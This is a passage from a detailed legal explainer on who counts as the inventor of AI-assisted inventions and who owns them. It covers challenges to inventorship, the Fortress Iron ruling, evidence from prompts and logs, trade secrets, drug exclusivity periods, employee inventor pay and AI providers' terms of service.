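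A low threshold also allows more people to qualify as inventors. If influencing the result is enough, the engineer who built a specialised drug-design model and the colleague who prepared its training data may qualify alongside the chemist. The Japanese experts said that when a company works with an outside AI developer, the developer's staff could be joint inventors, and recommended dealing with the rights by contract.

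## How inventorship is checked and challenged

Patent offices rarely apply these tests. The USPTO presumes that the people named in an application are the inventors, and neither the EPO nor the German office checks. A company that names an employee and, unlike Thaler, doesn't volunteer the machine's role will usually get through examination, so inventorship disputes tend to start years later, when someone has money at stake.

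### Who can object

In the United States, the person challenging inventorship is often a competitor the patent owner has sued. Anyone accused of infringement, including someone who had nothing to do with the invention, can argue that the patent names the wrong inventors. If the challenger proves this and the owner cannot correct the names, the patent is invalid.

Omitted inventors can also sue to be added to a patent, but only if they have something to gain. Baker Botts' *Patent Invalidity Due to Incorrect Inventorship*, a law-firm note, contrasts two Federal Circuit cases. In *Larson v. Correct Craft* (2009), a man who had signed away his rights could not sue because he had no definite financial interest left and claimed no damage to his reputation. In *Shukh v. Seagate* (2015), the court accepted that damage to an inventor's reputation and job prospects could be enough to let him sue. Inventors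 who wait more than six years to sue after they should have known about the patent will probably lose their claim unless they can justify the delay.

Under section 256 of the US Patent Act, the USPTO can correct the inventors named on a patent if all the inventors and owners apply together, or a court can order the correction after "notice and hearing of all parties concerned". Since 2011 the owner has not needed to show that the mistake was innocent.

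European law gives competitors much less scope to challenge a patent over inventorship. Nobody can oppose a patent at the EPO on the ground that its owner had no right to it. National courts decide that question, and a person who wins while the application is pending can take it over, file a new one or ask the EPO to refuse it. After grant, section 72 of the UK Patents Act lets a person seek revocation on this ground only if a court or the patent office has already found that the patent should have been theirs, and they normally have to start within two years. In Germany, too, only the person whose invention was taken can raise the objection, and they can demand the patent instead. Britain lets anyone apply for a certificate that a person should not have been named as an inventor, but the certificate leaves the patent in force.

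These rules depend on a wrongly obtained patent having a victim. If a model devised the invention and the applicant named an employee who did nothing, there is no victim, and a British or German competitor may be unable to challenge the patent on that ground. The British competitor could try the apparently untested argument that the patent covers no "invention" at all, since the UK Supreme Court read that word in section 7 as meaning something a person devised.

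Thaler made a similar complaint in Japan about the invalidation trial, the patent office's procedure for cancelling a patent. Only the person entitled to the patent can argue there that the applicant had no right to it, and an AI-generated invention has no such person. The Intellectual Property High Court replied that the patent office can still refuse the application on that ground, and that a defendant sued for infringement can still raise the same objection.

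The Japanese objection that the applicant has no right to the patent works even when nobody else has that right. But the office will refuse the application only if it learns what happened, and a competitor can raise the objection only after being sued. A company deciding whether to build a factory therefore cannot use this ground to have the patent invalidated first.

| Country | What can the person with the real right obtain? | What can a competitor with no right do? |
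|---|---|---|
| United States | Correction, and a share of the patent unless they assigned it | Argue that the patent is invalid, usually when sued |
| Britain | Transfer or revocation | Obtain a certificate that the name is wrong |
| Germany | Transfer or revocation | Nothing on this ground |
| Japan | Transfer or invalidation | Raise the point as a defence when sued |

### *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*

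The American rule can be harsh even when everyone involved is human. *Fortress Iron L.P. v. Digger Specialties, Inc.* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, sets out the facts of the leading case. In March 2013 Matthew Sherstad, who owned the railing company Fortress Iron, thought of selling a cable railing as a ready-assembled panel. His employee Kevin Burt sketched it, and a Chinese factory built prototypes under the supervision of YD, which handled quality control for Fortress.

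The cables twisted when workers tightened them. Hua-Ping Huang, a YD employee, suggested using square fittings in square holes, and his colleague Alfonso Lin suggested ways to strengthen the structure. Fortress used both men's ideas in the final design but named only Sherstad and Burt on its two patents.

Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement in 2021. Digger found out about Lin and Huang during the lawsuit, and Fortress conceded that both were joint inventors. The USPTO added Lin at Fortress's request. The office does not add an omitted inventor without his signature, and Huang had left YD in 2016 without giving an address, so Fortress asked the court to add him. The judge refused because nobody could give Huang notice. She held both patents invalid because Fortress could not correct them.

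On 2 April 2026 the Federal Circuit affirmed her decision. Judge Lourie, who had dissented over the T-cell patent in the AZT case, wrote the opinion. Fortress argued that Huang had nothing at stake because Chinese law gave his rights to YD, which had assigned them to Fortress. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) quotes the court's reply that inventors are "where it all begins", even if they later assign their interests. An omitted inventor whom both sides recognise is therefore a "party concerned" and must receive notice, even if he has nothing to gain or lose.

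Fortress also argued that naming one true inventor is enough, because the Patent Act offers a patent to "whoever" invents something. The court answered that "'Whoever' does not mean less than all." Under section 256, a mistake about inventors does not invalidate a patent "if it can be corrected", so the court inferred that a mistake that cannot be corrected does invalidate it.

A month later Fortress asked the court to reconsider. Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) reports that after losing, the company looked for Huang again, found him, and asked the USPTO to add his name. Fortress warns that the ruling gives every inventor a "de facto kill switch". For example, an engineer who moved to a competitor could destroy her old employer's patent by insisting that her name be removed.

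This seems exaggerated. Section 256 requires a court to give the inventor a hearing, but it does not require his consent, so a judge could presumably name him over his objection. The outcome of the two requests does not appear to have been reported.

Fortress could have avoided this problem by naming Huang when it first applied. The Patent Act lets an applicant sign a substitute statement for an inventor it cannot find after a diligent search.

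### One claim without a human inventor

Lawyers soon applied the ruling to AI. In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, Goldstein and Holman (2026) argue that AI systems are already inventing or co-inventing drugs, and that the USPTO avoids the problem by calling them tools. They point out that a missing human inventor can, at least in principle, be found and added to a patent, but an AI system never can. They therefore fear that if an AI system supplied part of the conception, the patent has an inventorship error with no legal remedy.

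According to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the law firm Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could act as a "poison pill" and invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people devised.

*Fortress Iron* does not make a patent invalid for failing to name an AI system. Huang, the inventor omitted in that case, was human, and both sides agreed that he was an inventor. Under *Thaler v. Vidal*, only humans can be inventors, so a patent that lists every human inventor omits no inventor, whatever the model contributed. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* concludes that patents omitting an AI joint inventor would be invalid, but it assumes that an AI system can be a true joint inventor, which American law rejects.

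Suppose a patent has ten claims, and a chemist devised nine of them while a model devised the tenth. Each claim needs at least one human who contributed to its conception, as Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions* notes, so the tenth claim is invalid. The list of inventors is still correct, because the chemist belongs on it for the other nine claims and no one else is missing. Under Section 253 of the Patent Act, one invalid claim does not invalidate the others, and the owner can disclaim it.

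A court could still disagree. Judges treat a wrong list of inventors as a defect in the entire patent, and the trial judge in *Fortress Iron* invalidated both patents without asking which claims used Huang's square fittings. A challenger to the chemist's patent would have to persuade a court to treat a claim with no inventor the same way as the omission of an inventor from the patent. The reported reasoning in *Fortress Iron* does not require a court to do so.

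The danger is greater if the model devised something essential to every claim, because then none of the owner's claims is safe. It is greatest when the only person named did nothing inventive. Sterne Kessler's *When AI Is the Inventor, the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing* warns that listing such a person does not cure the lack of an inventor and adds a second defect. Removing the name would leave no inventor listed. Such a patent was already vulnerable before *Fortress Iron*, but the case closed off one defence. The Federal Circuit rejected Fortress's argument that Congress abolished this kind of invalidity in 2011, when it repealed the section of the Patent Act that courts had usually relied on.

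For most companies, the more likely problem is a patent that omits a human inventor. A project that uses AI may involve a contractor who prepares the data, a supplier's engineer who adapts the model and a consultant who tests the results. If one of them contributed to the conception of the invention but was not named and can no longer be found, the owner is in the same position as Fortress.

Nixon Peabody expects defendants to argue often that a patent is invalid because a machine did the inventing, but this is still a prediction. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) works through the consequences of that argument in detail, but relies on cases about human inventors. Neither source identifies a patent that anyone has challenged for lack of a human inventor.

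### Prompts, logs and notebooks

American courts presume that an issued patent names the right inventors, and a challenger must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil disputes. For each claim, the court decides what it covers and compares that with what each person contributed. Someone who says he was left out generally needs more than his own testimony. Baker Botts explains that documents from the time of the invention are often the most persuasive evidence.

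If an AI system made the invention, there may be no person left off the patent who could testify. A challenger would have to rely mainly on the owner's files and employees, through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Digger learned about Lin and Huang only because Fortress had sued it.

Prompts are weaker evidence of conception than they look. IPWatchdog gives the example of an engineer who asks a model to "propose a mechanism that resists rotation during installation". The prompt may be recorded with her name and the exact time, but it proves only that she had a goal. The model's answer proves that the system produced a design, but not that she had it in mind.

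Records of the options she rejected may be more useful. If the model generated twenty mechanisms and she can explain why one works and the others do not, then according to IPWatchdog she has essentially described the invention as precisely as the law demands. Companies tend to keep only the chosen design. But under the strict reading of conception, even a complete record would not help her if she understood the winning design only because she got it from the model.

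The law firm Nixon Peabody gives more weight to prompts, suggesting that companies ask inventors for prompts specific enough to show that the AI was only carrying out human instructions. In its example, someone gives the AI genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and tells it to find genes that meet stated conditions. If the request is vaguer, such as to find any possible treatment in all the available cancer data, the firm would also want evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards.

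The specific prompt is better evidence, but the person who wrote it still did not know which genes the system would find. Under the AZT case, the prompt looks more like a research plan than a finished idea, unless the patent claims the search method.

The burden of proof also creates an incentive to keep fewer records. IPWatchdog notes that records too sparse to show who conceived an invention also can't prove that the named inventor didn't. A company that let a model do the inventing and kept no logs could therefore be safer in court than one that honestly recorded everything.

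Not disclosing AI use also carries risks. Employees can be questioned under oath, and Nixon Peabody warns that public AI tools can leave records that an opponent may obtain. According to IPWatchdog, the presumption that the named inventors are correct does not help when a buyer or licensee investigates the patent, or in a derivation proceeding, where one applicant accuses another of taking their invention. It recommends that the inventor write a dated statement at the time of the invention, describing the solution and what the AI system did and did not contribute.

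### The inventor's oath

Each inventor named in a US patent application must also sign an oath or declaration under section 115 of the Patent Act. In it, she states that she believes she is the original inventor, or an original joint inventor, of something the application claims, and acknowledges that a wilful false statement is punishable by a fine or up to five years in prison.

The inventor's oath concerns what the signer believes. An engineer who studied a model's finished design and sincerely thinks she conceived it has not lied, even if a court later takes the strict view and disagrees, especially while the law is this unsettled. A manager who signs knowing that he contributed nothing has lied.

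A deliberate lie can also make the patent unenforceable, under a doctrine called inequitable conduct. Since *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the challenger has had to prove that the USPTO would not have granted the patent had it known the truth, and that the applicant specifically intended to deceive it. IPWatchdog considers this risk smaller than it looks, because poor records are not evidence of intent. An email in which someone admits that the model came up with the invention but asks to be named as the inventor would be evidence of intent.

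### Pricing the uncertainty

Some of this risk will affect patent prices before any court rules on it. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that valuations should treat uncertainty about who made an AI-assisted invention as a separate kind of intellectual-property risk. In a simple case, if a patent would be worth $50 million when valid and nothing otherwise, a buyer who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing it over inventorship should pay at most $45 million. Without decided cases, however, the 10 per cent is a guess. A buyer can at least ask for the laboratory records, and for the current address of everyone who worked on the project.

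## Discoveries without a patent

A company can still profit from an invention that has no legal inventor. It can keep the invention secret, publish it so that nobody else can patent it, or, if the invention is a medicine, rely on rules that delay the approval of copies. None of these options requires a human inventor. Secrecy and publication are also open to anyone who discovers something that patent law excludes, such as a theorem.

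### Mathematics and laws of nature

A theorem cannot be patented in the United States, Europe or Japan, however hard it was to prove. The US Patent Act lists the kinds of thing that a patent can cover, and the courts have added exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, including mathematics. The European Patent Convention excludes discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods, but only "as such". Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's study for Japan's patent office explains that the European Patent Office's boards look for technical character in the claimed invention as a whole. German courts require instructions for using controllable natural forces to achieve a predictable result, and Japan's Patent Act requires a technical idea that uses the laws of nature.

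The usual justification for excluding mathematics and natural laws from patents is that everyone needs them for further research, so a patent on one would cover uses its owner had never thought of. In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected claims to a way of converting numbers into binary form because the patent would in practice have covered the formula. But in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), it allowed claims to a process for moulding rubber that measured the temperature inside the press and used a well-known equation to calculate when to open it. Everyone else could still use the equation for other purposes.

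American courts now ask whether a claim is directed to one of the exceptions and, if so, whether it adds something inventive. Telling people to run the formula on an ordinary computer does not count as inventive. The test has many critics, and in March 2026 a bill to change it was before the US Senate.

Mathematicians can be inventors if their work solves a technical problem. Cook's *Patented application of linear algebra* describes a patent that he and Brian Beckman obtained on work for the chip company GSI Technology. Cook's contribution was to express low-level operations on sheets of bits in the language of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices.

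### The algorithms of autumn 2026

OpenAI's recent results fall on both sides of this line. On 2 October 2026, the company published half of its matrix multiplication result, the proof that the exponent can be as low as 9/4. In November it published the other half and settled the minimum number of operations needed for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. For N samples, this minimum grows roughly as N times the square root of log N, while the standard method takes about N log N. Maier (2026) points out in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the transform runs in every MRI scanner and mobile phone.

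The proofs that no method can do better offer nothing to patent, because an engineer can't build anything from them. The faster methods might be patentable, depending on what is claimed. Multiplying matrices in a certain way, for no particular purpose, would count as mathematics, but a claim to an MRI scanner that uses a new transform to produce images sooner would have a much better chance because it would cover an improved machine. However, Maier says the matrix result would not change practical computing, since it concerns how the number of operations grows as the matrices become very large. The Fourier result also counts operations in a theoretical model, so there may not yet be a better scanner to claim.

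No report of a patent application on either result had appeared by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that OpenAI did not file one, because an application filed on 2 October 2026 would normally stay unpublished until April 2028. OpenAI does use the patent system. Private Law Theory's *OpenAI’s granted large language model (LLM) patents* counted eleven OpenAI patents and applications published in one year, and IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that the company was seeking unusually fast grants.

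According to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI attributed the October result to an unnamed internal model, and the November paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. If OpenAI did not file before publishing, it has lost most of its chances of a European patent, because Europe has no general grace period. The United States gives inventors a year to file after a disclosure, but only if the disclosure came from the inventor. To use that year, a company in this position would first have to identify a human inventor from whom the disclosure came.

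### Defensive publication

Companies sometimes publish an idea they do not intend to patent so that they can keep using it. This is called defensive publication. It is cheap and works in every country at once, but competitors can use the idea too.

In Europe and Japan, a publication defeats a later patent for lack of novelty only if a skilled person could carry out what it describes. American examiners presume that a publication meets this standard, and the applicant has to prove otherwise. A company that announces that its model has found a better catalyst, but doesn't explain how to make it, therefore does little to stop others from patenting the catalyst.

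Publication also doesn't prevent others from patenting improvements. After OpenAI's October paper, the researcher Rafael Pass produced an independent proof that shows how to construct the method. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had published an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. If the subject had been a catalyst, others could have patented any improvement that was not obvious, and the original publisher would then have needed their permission to use it.

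### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. EU law protects whoever lawfully controls the information, whether a person or a company. Protection does not depend on how the information was created, so a manufacturing process that an AI system devised alone can qualify.

| | Patent | Trade secret |
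|---|---|---|
| Is a human inventor necessary? | Yes | No |
| How long does it last? | Usually 20 years from filing | Until the information becomes public |
| What if a rival makes the same discovery independently? | The rival needs permission to use it | The rival can use it, publish it or try to patent it |
| What if a rival buys the product and takes it apart? | The rival still needs permission | The rival can generally use what it learns |
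| What if an employee takes the information to a rival? | The owner can stop the rival's use | The holder can sue for misuse |

Secrecy is useless for an invention that anyone can understand by looking at it, such as Thaler's food container or flashing beacon. A drug molecule is almost as hard to keep secret, because chemists can analyse the tablet and regulators publish the active ingredient. Manufacturing processes are much easier to hide, since the temperatures, catalysts and order of steps may leave no trace in the finished product. Recipes for materials fall in between, because a laboratory can find out which metals an alloy contains, but perhaps not how the manufacturer heated and cooled it. If an AI model stays on its owner's servers, competitors can see only its answers, although they can learn something from those.

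Trade secrets that come from an AI system may not last as long as older ones. If a model found a better catalyst as quickly as OpenAI's model proved its theorems, a competitor with an equally capable model could legally ask it the same question and perhaps get the same answer. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but a company that expects to keep a secret for decades should consider this risk.

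A company that keeps a discovery secret may also be unable to patent it later. In the United States, a company that sells products made by a secret process for more than a year can no longer patent the process. The Federal Circuit confirmed this in *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), a case about an artificial sweetener.

#### When a competitor patents the secret

A competitor that finds the same process, and has a human inventor to name, may obtain a patent on it. The company that was already using the process then needs a prior-user right to continue. In the United States, it must show by clear and convincing evidence that it was using the process commercially at least a year before the competitor filed or, if earlier, disclosed the invention. Germany also accepts preparations for use, but the right is limited to the needs of the user's own business, and the user can transfer it only with that business.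 Europe has no single prior-user right, so using the process at a factory in Germany does not protect its use at a second factory in France.

AI-generated inventions fit these rules badly. The Japanese provision covers someone who made the invention independently or learned of it from a person who did. The experts consulted by Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting did not object to giving the right to users of AI-generated inventions, but some thought the present wording would be difficult to read that way. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2012 that a prior user must have understood the invention well enough to know that it could be carried out, so producing the right result by accident is not enough. On that reasoning, a company that let an AI system adjust its reactor and never looked at what had changed might have no right to continue.

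The company would also have to prove that its AI system reached the invention first and independently of the competitor. Several interviewees in Japan expected that this would require keeping the system and its data as evidence. Some worried on behalf of patent owners that competitors would too easily claim that their AI had been using the invention all along.

#### Using another company's AI system

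A chemist who types an unpublished recipe into an online AI service discloses it to the company that runs the service. Whether this destroys the recipe's novelty depends mainly on what the company is allowed to do with it. If the company has a duty of confidentiality, it does not count as the public, and the disclosure creates no prior art. Under the EPO's case law, however, telling even one person who is free to pass the information on can make it public. A business contract that requires confidentiality and forbids training on customers' data is therefore much safer than a free account whose terms allow staff to read and reuse what people type.

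The same terms matter for trade secrets, because a court will ask whether the holder took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The worst cases are those where the information gets out, for example because the chemist shares the conversation through a public link, or the supplier trains a new model on it and that model outputs the recipe to a stranger. Akopyan (2026), in *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights*, accepts that some warnings about AI and lost patent rights are justified, but thinks most get the cause wrong, and blames bad channels and bad judgment. That seems right, since emailing the recipe to a contractor without a confidentiality agreement would create much the same risk.

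### What an unpatented drug still gets

Medicines have a separate form of protection called regulatory exclusivity. For a fixed period after approving a new drug, the regulator will not approve copies that rely on the original company's trials. The period does not depend on who or what devised the molecule. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* notes that some drugs have exclusivity but no patent.

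The EU has changed its regulatory protection periods for drugs. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), the new laws appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028. Bird & Bird's *The EU Pharma Package* explains that drugs will keep the old periods if their makers apply for approval before the new rules apply.

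| Type of drug | United States | EU, old rules | EU, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical drug | 5 years | 10 years, or 11 | 9 years, up to 11 |
| New biologic (a drug made from living cells, such as an antibody) | 12 years | 10 years, or 11 | 9 years, up to 11 |
| Drug for a rare disease | 7 years | 10 years | 9 years, up to 11 |

The biologics figure comes from Chambers' *Life Sciences and Pharma IP 2026* (2026), and the EU figures for rare diseases from Hogan Lovells' *EU Pharma Law Package*. In the United States, studies in children can add six months, and certain new antibiotics get five more years. In the EU, competitors cannot rely on the original trial data for the first eight of the nine years, and in the ninth they can apply for approval but not sell. A company can earn a tenth year if the drug meets an unmet medical need, or if it contains a new active substance and the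 company meets certain conditions on how it ran the trials and where it first applied. It can earn another year for an important new use. The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026) adds that a company that develops a priority antibiotic will receive a voucher for one extra year. The company can use the voucher on another product, and the extra year can raise the maximum to 12.

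Suppose an AI system designs a new chemical drug, no human qualifies as its inventor, and US and EU regulators approve it in January 2030 under these rules. In the United States, nobody can apply to sell a generic copy until January 2035. Competitors can normally apply a year earlier if they challenge a patent, as Mayer Brown's *Regulatory Exclusivity for Novel Drugs and Biologics* (2023) explains, but this drug has none. The law firm Finnegan estimates that the time the FDA needs to review the copy often extends the five years to six or seven. In the EU, generics could go on sale in January 2039, or in January 2041 if the company earned both extensions. If the drug were a biologic, its US protection would last until January 2042.

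A patent filed ten years before approval would expire in January 2040, although extensions for the time spent on trials could add several years. The company would therefore lose the most from not having a patent on chemical drugs in the United States. For a biologic there, regulatory exclusivity would last two years longer than the basic patent term.

But regulatory exclusivity has gaps. It starts only on approval, so for the ten years of development the company has no right to stop a competitor from working on the same molecule. Even after approval, a competitor can usually seek its own approval if it runs its own trials. The American rule for rare diseases is stronger. According to an FDA summary, it blocks even a full application for the same drug and disease. Investors may also be unwilling to pay for trials when the protection depends on finishing them first. An AI-designed battery material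 gets no comparable protection, because copying it doesn't require a medicines regulator's approval.

### Does refusing patents lead to secrecy?

People who want patents for AI-generated inventions often argue that companies would otherwise keep the inventions secret. The most direct evidence comes from the Japanese study, in which Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting asked 11 companies and research bodies what would happen if such inventions could not be patented. Respondents could choose several answers. Seven expected an effect on investment in equipment and development, five expected an effect on the incentive to seek patents, and two expected no effect on anything listed. Secrecy was not on the list, but a drug company, a chemical company and a research institute raised it themselves.

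These are predictions by 11 organisations, which the researchers selected partly because they file many patents or work in industries that depend on them. Not all were worried. One electronics company expected little change because it uses AI to run its business rather than to produce inventions, and another thought companies would keep investing in an AI system that could invent without limit, with or without patents.

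Older research on human inventors suggests that secrecy is common even when patents are available. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 and found that most manufacturing industries relied more on secrecy and on being first to market than on patents. Many AI-generated processes would probably stay secret regardless of the law on inventorship.

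Petra Moser's 2005 study of nearly 15,000 exhibits at the world fairs of 1851 and 1876 comes closer to testing what happens without patents. Inventors from countries without patent laws concentrated on a few industries in which patents mattered less. If companies using AI reacted similarly, they would put more effort into factory processes and less into products that are easy to copy. Some inventions would then never be made, which may be a greater loss to the public than companies keeping others secret.

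Companies can also name an employee as the inventor and not mention the AI, which is easier than keeping the invention secret. The chemical company in the Japanese study thought it would be hard to tell AI-generated inventions from those with a human contribution. If so, companies would probably patent many AI-designed products rather than keep them secret.

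## Which person or company ends up with the rights

A company that names an employee as inventor still needs a legal basis for acquiring the employee's patent rights. Other firms that supplied the model, data or money may also want a share, but patent law gives most of them nothing by default. Ownership therefore depends mainly on employment law and contracts, including some that people accept by clicking a button online.

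### What each party has before any contract

WIPO notes that several of the people involved in an AI-assisted invention may be joint inventors. The table covers the simplest case, in which only the user contributed enough to be an inventor.

| Party | Default position | Usual way of getting more |
|---|---|---|
| User | Has the right to the patent, unless a statute gives it to her employer | – |
| User's employer | Varies by country | Employment contract or statute |
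| Developer of the model | Nothing | Contract with the user's company |
| Company that provides access to the model | Nothing | Terms of service |
| Data supplier | Nothing | Data licence |
| Funder | Nothing | Grant agreement, or a statute for some public money |

The developer and the provider of an AI model can be different companies. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, customers can use its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

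Owning or building a general-purpose model normally gives a developer no right to a customer's invention, as Thaler's failed accession argument and the USPTO's transaxle example showed. Even a patent on the model would not extend to drugs found with it. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), Housey owned patents on a method of testing whether a substance affects a protein, and argued that Bayer infringed them by importing a drug discovered with that method. The Federal Circuit held that the rule on products of a patented process covers goods manufactured by the process, not information it yields. A developer who wants a share in a customer's drug therefore has to negotiate for it.

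A hospital that supplies patient records is in much the same position, although its staff would have a better argument in Switzerland, where the Federal Administrative Court counted supplying data as a relevant contribution. Paying for research doesn't by itself give a funder the rights. Even a statute on funded inventions may leave the first right with the inventor, as Stanford learned when its argument about federal research money failed.

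### Employees and employers

American employees own what they invent unless they agreed otherwise in a contract or were hired to make that particular invention. In *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp.* (1933), two government radio researchers kept their patents on inventions outside their assigned tasks, although they had used the government's laboratory. The government got only a shop right, which let it use the inventions for free. An employer would have a similarly weak claim to an invention if it had only paid for the AI account the employee used.

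Most research employers require new staff to assign future inventions to them. Some states limit these contracts. California, for example, exempts inventions that an employee makes entirely in her own time without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless they relate to the employer's business or result from her work for it. A chemist who uses the company's AI subscription for a weekend project may lose that protection, because the subscription is arguably the employer's equipment.

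A German statute requires an employee to report any invention that arose from her job. The invention then passes to the employer unless the employer releases it within four months. An employer that keeps the invention owes the employee reasonable payment. In Japan, a contract or company rule can give the employer the right to an invention from the moment it is made. Otherwise, the right starts with the employee, and the employer gets only free use of the invention. An employer that takes the right must give the employee a reasonable benefit, which can be money or something else of economic value, such as share options.

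### Inventors' pay

American law gives employed inventors no general right to extra pay. Many companies pay a fixed bonus for each patent application, and they could change the bonus whether or not AI was involved.

In Germany, an employee's pay for an invention depends on how much the company helped. Companies and arbitrators still use non-binding official guidelines from 1959, which multiply the value of the invention by the employee's share. That share depends on three scores, which measure how far the employee found the problem herself, how far she solved it without the company's help, and her position in the company. The second score falls if the company provided technical aids, such as equipment, that contributed substantially to the invention, and an AI system seems to fit that description.

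Suppose an invention is worth €1 million and a development chemist scores 2 for the problem, 3 for the solution and 4 for her position. Her total of 9 gives her 18 per cent, or €180,000. If using the company's AI system reduces her solution score to 1, her total of 7 gives her 13 per cent, or €130,000.

AI can also raise an individual's pay, because joint inventors divide the payment and none of it goes to the AI. If the model replaced a colleague who would have received half, the remaining chemist would receive €130,000 instead of €90,000, which is half of €180,000. German university researchers don't face the reduction, because the statute gives them 30 per cent of the income from an invention, whatever tools they used.

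When a Japanese court has to set the payment an employer owes an employee for an invention, it considers the employer's profit, costs and contribution. Courts can assess these very differently. In 2004 the Tokyo District Court put Shuji Nakamura's contribution to his blue light-emitting diode invention at 50 per cent and ordered his former employer, Nichia, to pay him 20 billion yen. The parties settled the next year for about 840 million yen, after the Tokyo High Court proposed terms that put his contribution at 5 per cent. A company that paid for an expensive AI system could also argue that its employee's contribution was small.

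No German or Japanese court appears to have decided a pay dispute over an AI-assisted invention. In such a dispute, an employer that stressed the AI's role to reduce the payment would weaken its own defense of the patent, which relies on the employee's contribution. If it claimed that the employee had contributed nothing, to avoid paying her at all, it would be admitting that the patent names the wrong inventor.

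### When several parties own the patent

If a supplier's engineer contributes to the invention, the supplier may become a co-owner with the user's company. In the United States, contributing to a single claim can be enough. *Ethicon v. United States Surgical* (1998) concerned a surgical instrument patent with 55 claims. Ethicon held a licence from the only named inventor and sued U.S. Surgical for infringement. U.S. Surgical then took a licence from Young Jae Choi, an electronics technician who had worked on the project. The courts held that Choi was a joint inventor of two claims, which made him a co-owner of the entire patent. The lawsuit failed because he refused to join it.

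If a model developer's engineer adapts a system to one customer's problem, the engineer could count as a co-inventor of what the customer discovers with it. The customer could then have to share ownership of the patent and, like Ethicon in Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical, be unable to sue for infringement unless the co-owner joins the suit. The rules for co-owners vary by country, and a contract can normally replace them.

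| Country | Use the invention alone? | License others alone? | Sell one's share alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, without paying the others | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | No | No |
| Germany | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No |

The American rule on co-owned patents suits a large manufacturer better than a university, because the manufacturer can use the invention itself without sharing the profits. A university usually earns money only by licensing, and it will struggle to sell an exclusive licence while a co-owner can license the same patent to anyone. Co-owners of British and Japanese patents can block each other's licences.

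### What the AI companies' terms provide

OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers whatever rights the companies have in a model's output. The main differences concern training and restrictions on use. Individuals agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which has a separate version for Europe, or Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Businesses agree to OpenAI's *Services Agreement* or Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

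| Type of account | Who owns the output? | Does the provider train on the customer's content? | Barred uses include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual | User | Yes, unless the user opts out | Developing competing models; presenting output as human-generated when it was not |
| OpenAI, business | Customer | Only if the customer agrees | Developing competing AI models, with some exceptions |
| Anthropic, individual | User receives Anthropic's rights, if any | Yes, unless the user opts out | Developing competing products or services |
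| Anthropic, business | Customer | Only if the customer opts in | Building competing products or services |

The business terms date from May and June 2025 but were still in use in the second half of 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, found the same ownership clause in the *OpenAI Business Terms* on 19 August and had recorded no change in the *Anthropic Commercial Terms* by 21 October.

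A customer can own the output without owning a patent on it. Each company assigns its right, title and interest in the output "if any", and only as between itself and the customer. If the company has no right to a patent on the molecule, it transfers none. The clause still makes it hard for the company to claim the invention later. Both companies use the words "hereby assigns", the kind of immediate transfer that defeated Stanford's claim in the HIV case. Anthropic's assignment is subject to the customer's compliance with the terms, so someone could argue that a customer that broke them never received Anthropic's rights.

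The clause also does not guarantee that the output is unique. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar content, and a customer does not own the responses to other people's requests. Suppose two drug companies ask the same model for a molecule that blocks a particular protein, and both receive the same structure. Each owns its own copy of the answer. If each has an employee who counts as an inventor, the company that files first will normally have the better claim to a patent, and the other will have no grounds under the terms to object.

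In an older version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google promised not to claim ownership of generated content and reserved the right to generate the same content for others. It also added a similar promise about original content to its general consumer terms. Promising not to claim a right is slightly weaker than transferring it, but the difference would matter only if Google had a right to begin with.

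OpenAI's terms for individual users ban presenting output as human-generated. If ChatGPT designed a whole device and the user signed an oath that she was its inventor, OpenAI could argue that she had broken those terms. She would have a reasonable reply if she believed that understanding the design made her the inventor. OpenAI could close her account, but the breach would not by itself invalidate her patent. The restrictions listed in OpenAI's business agreement do not include an equivalent ban.

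#### If someone else already has a patent

A model may also propose a molecule that another company has patented. Anthropic promises to defend its business customers against some intellectual-property claims over outputs, but excludes claims that arise from "the practice of a patented invention contained in an Output". A customer that makes the molecule therefore bears the risk of a patent claim.

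OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, has no such express exclusion. OpenAI will cover claims that a business customer's use of output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer should have known of the likely infringement, changed the output, or combined it with products from elsewhere. At least one of these exceptions would probably apply to a drug company before it sold anything, so it should still search for existing patents.

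#### Products for scientists

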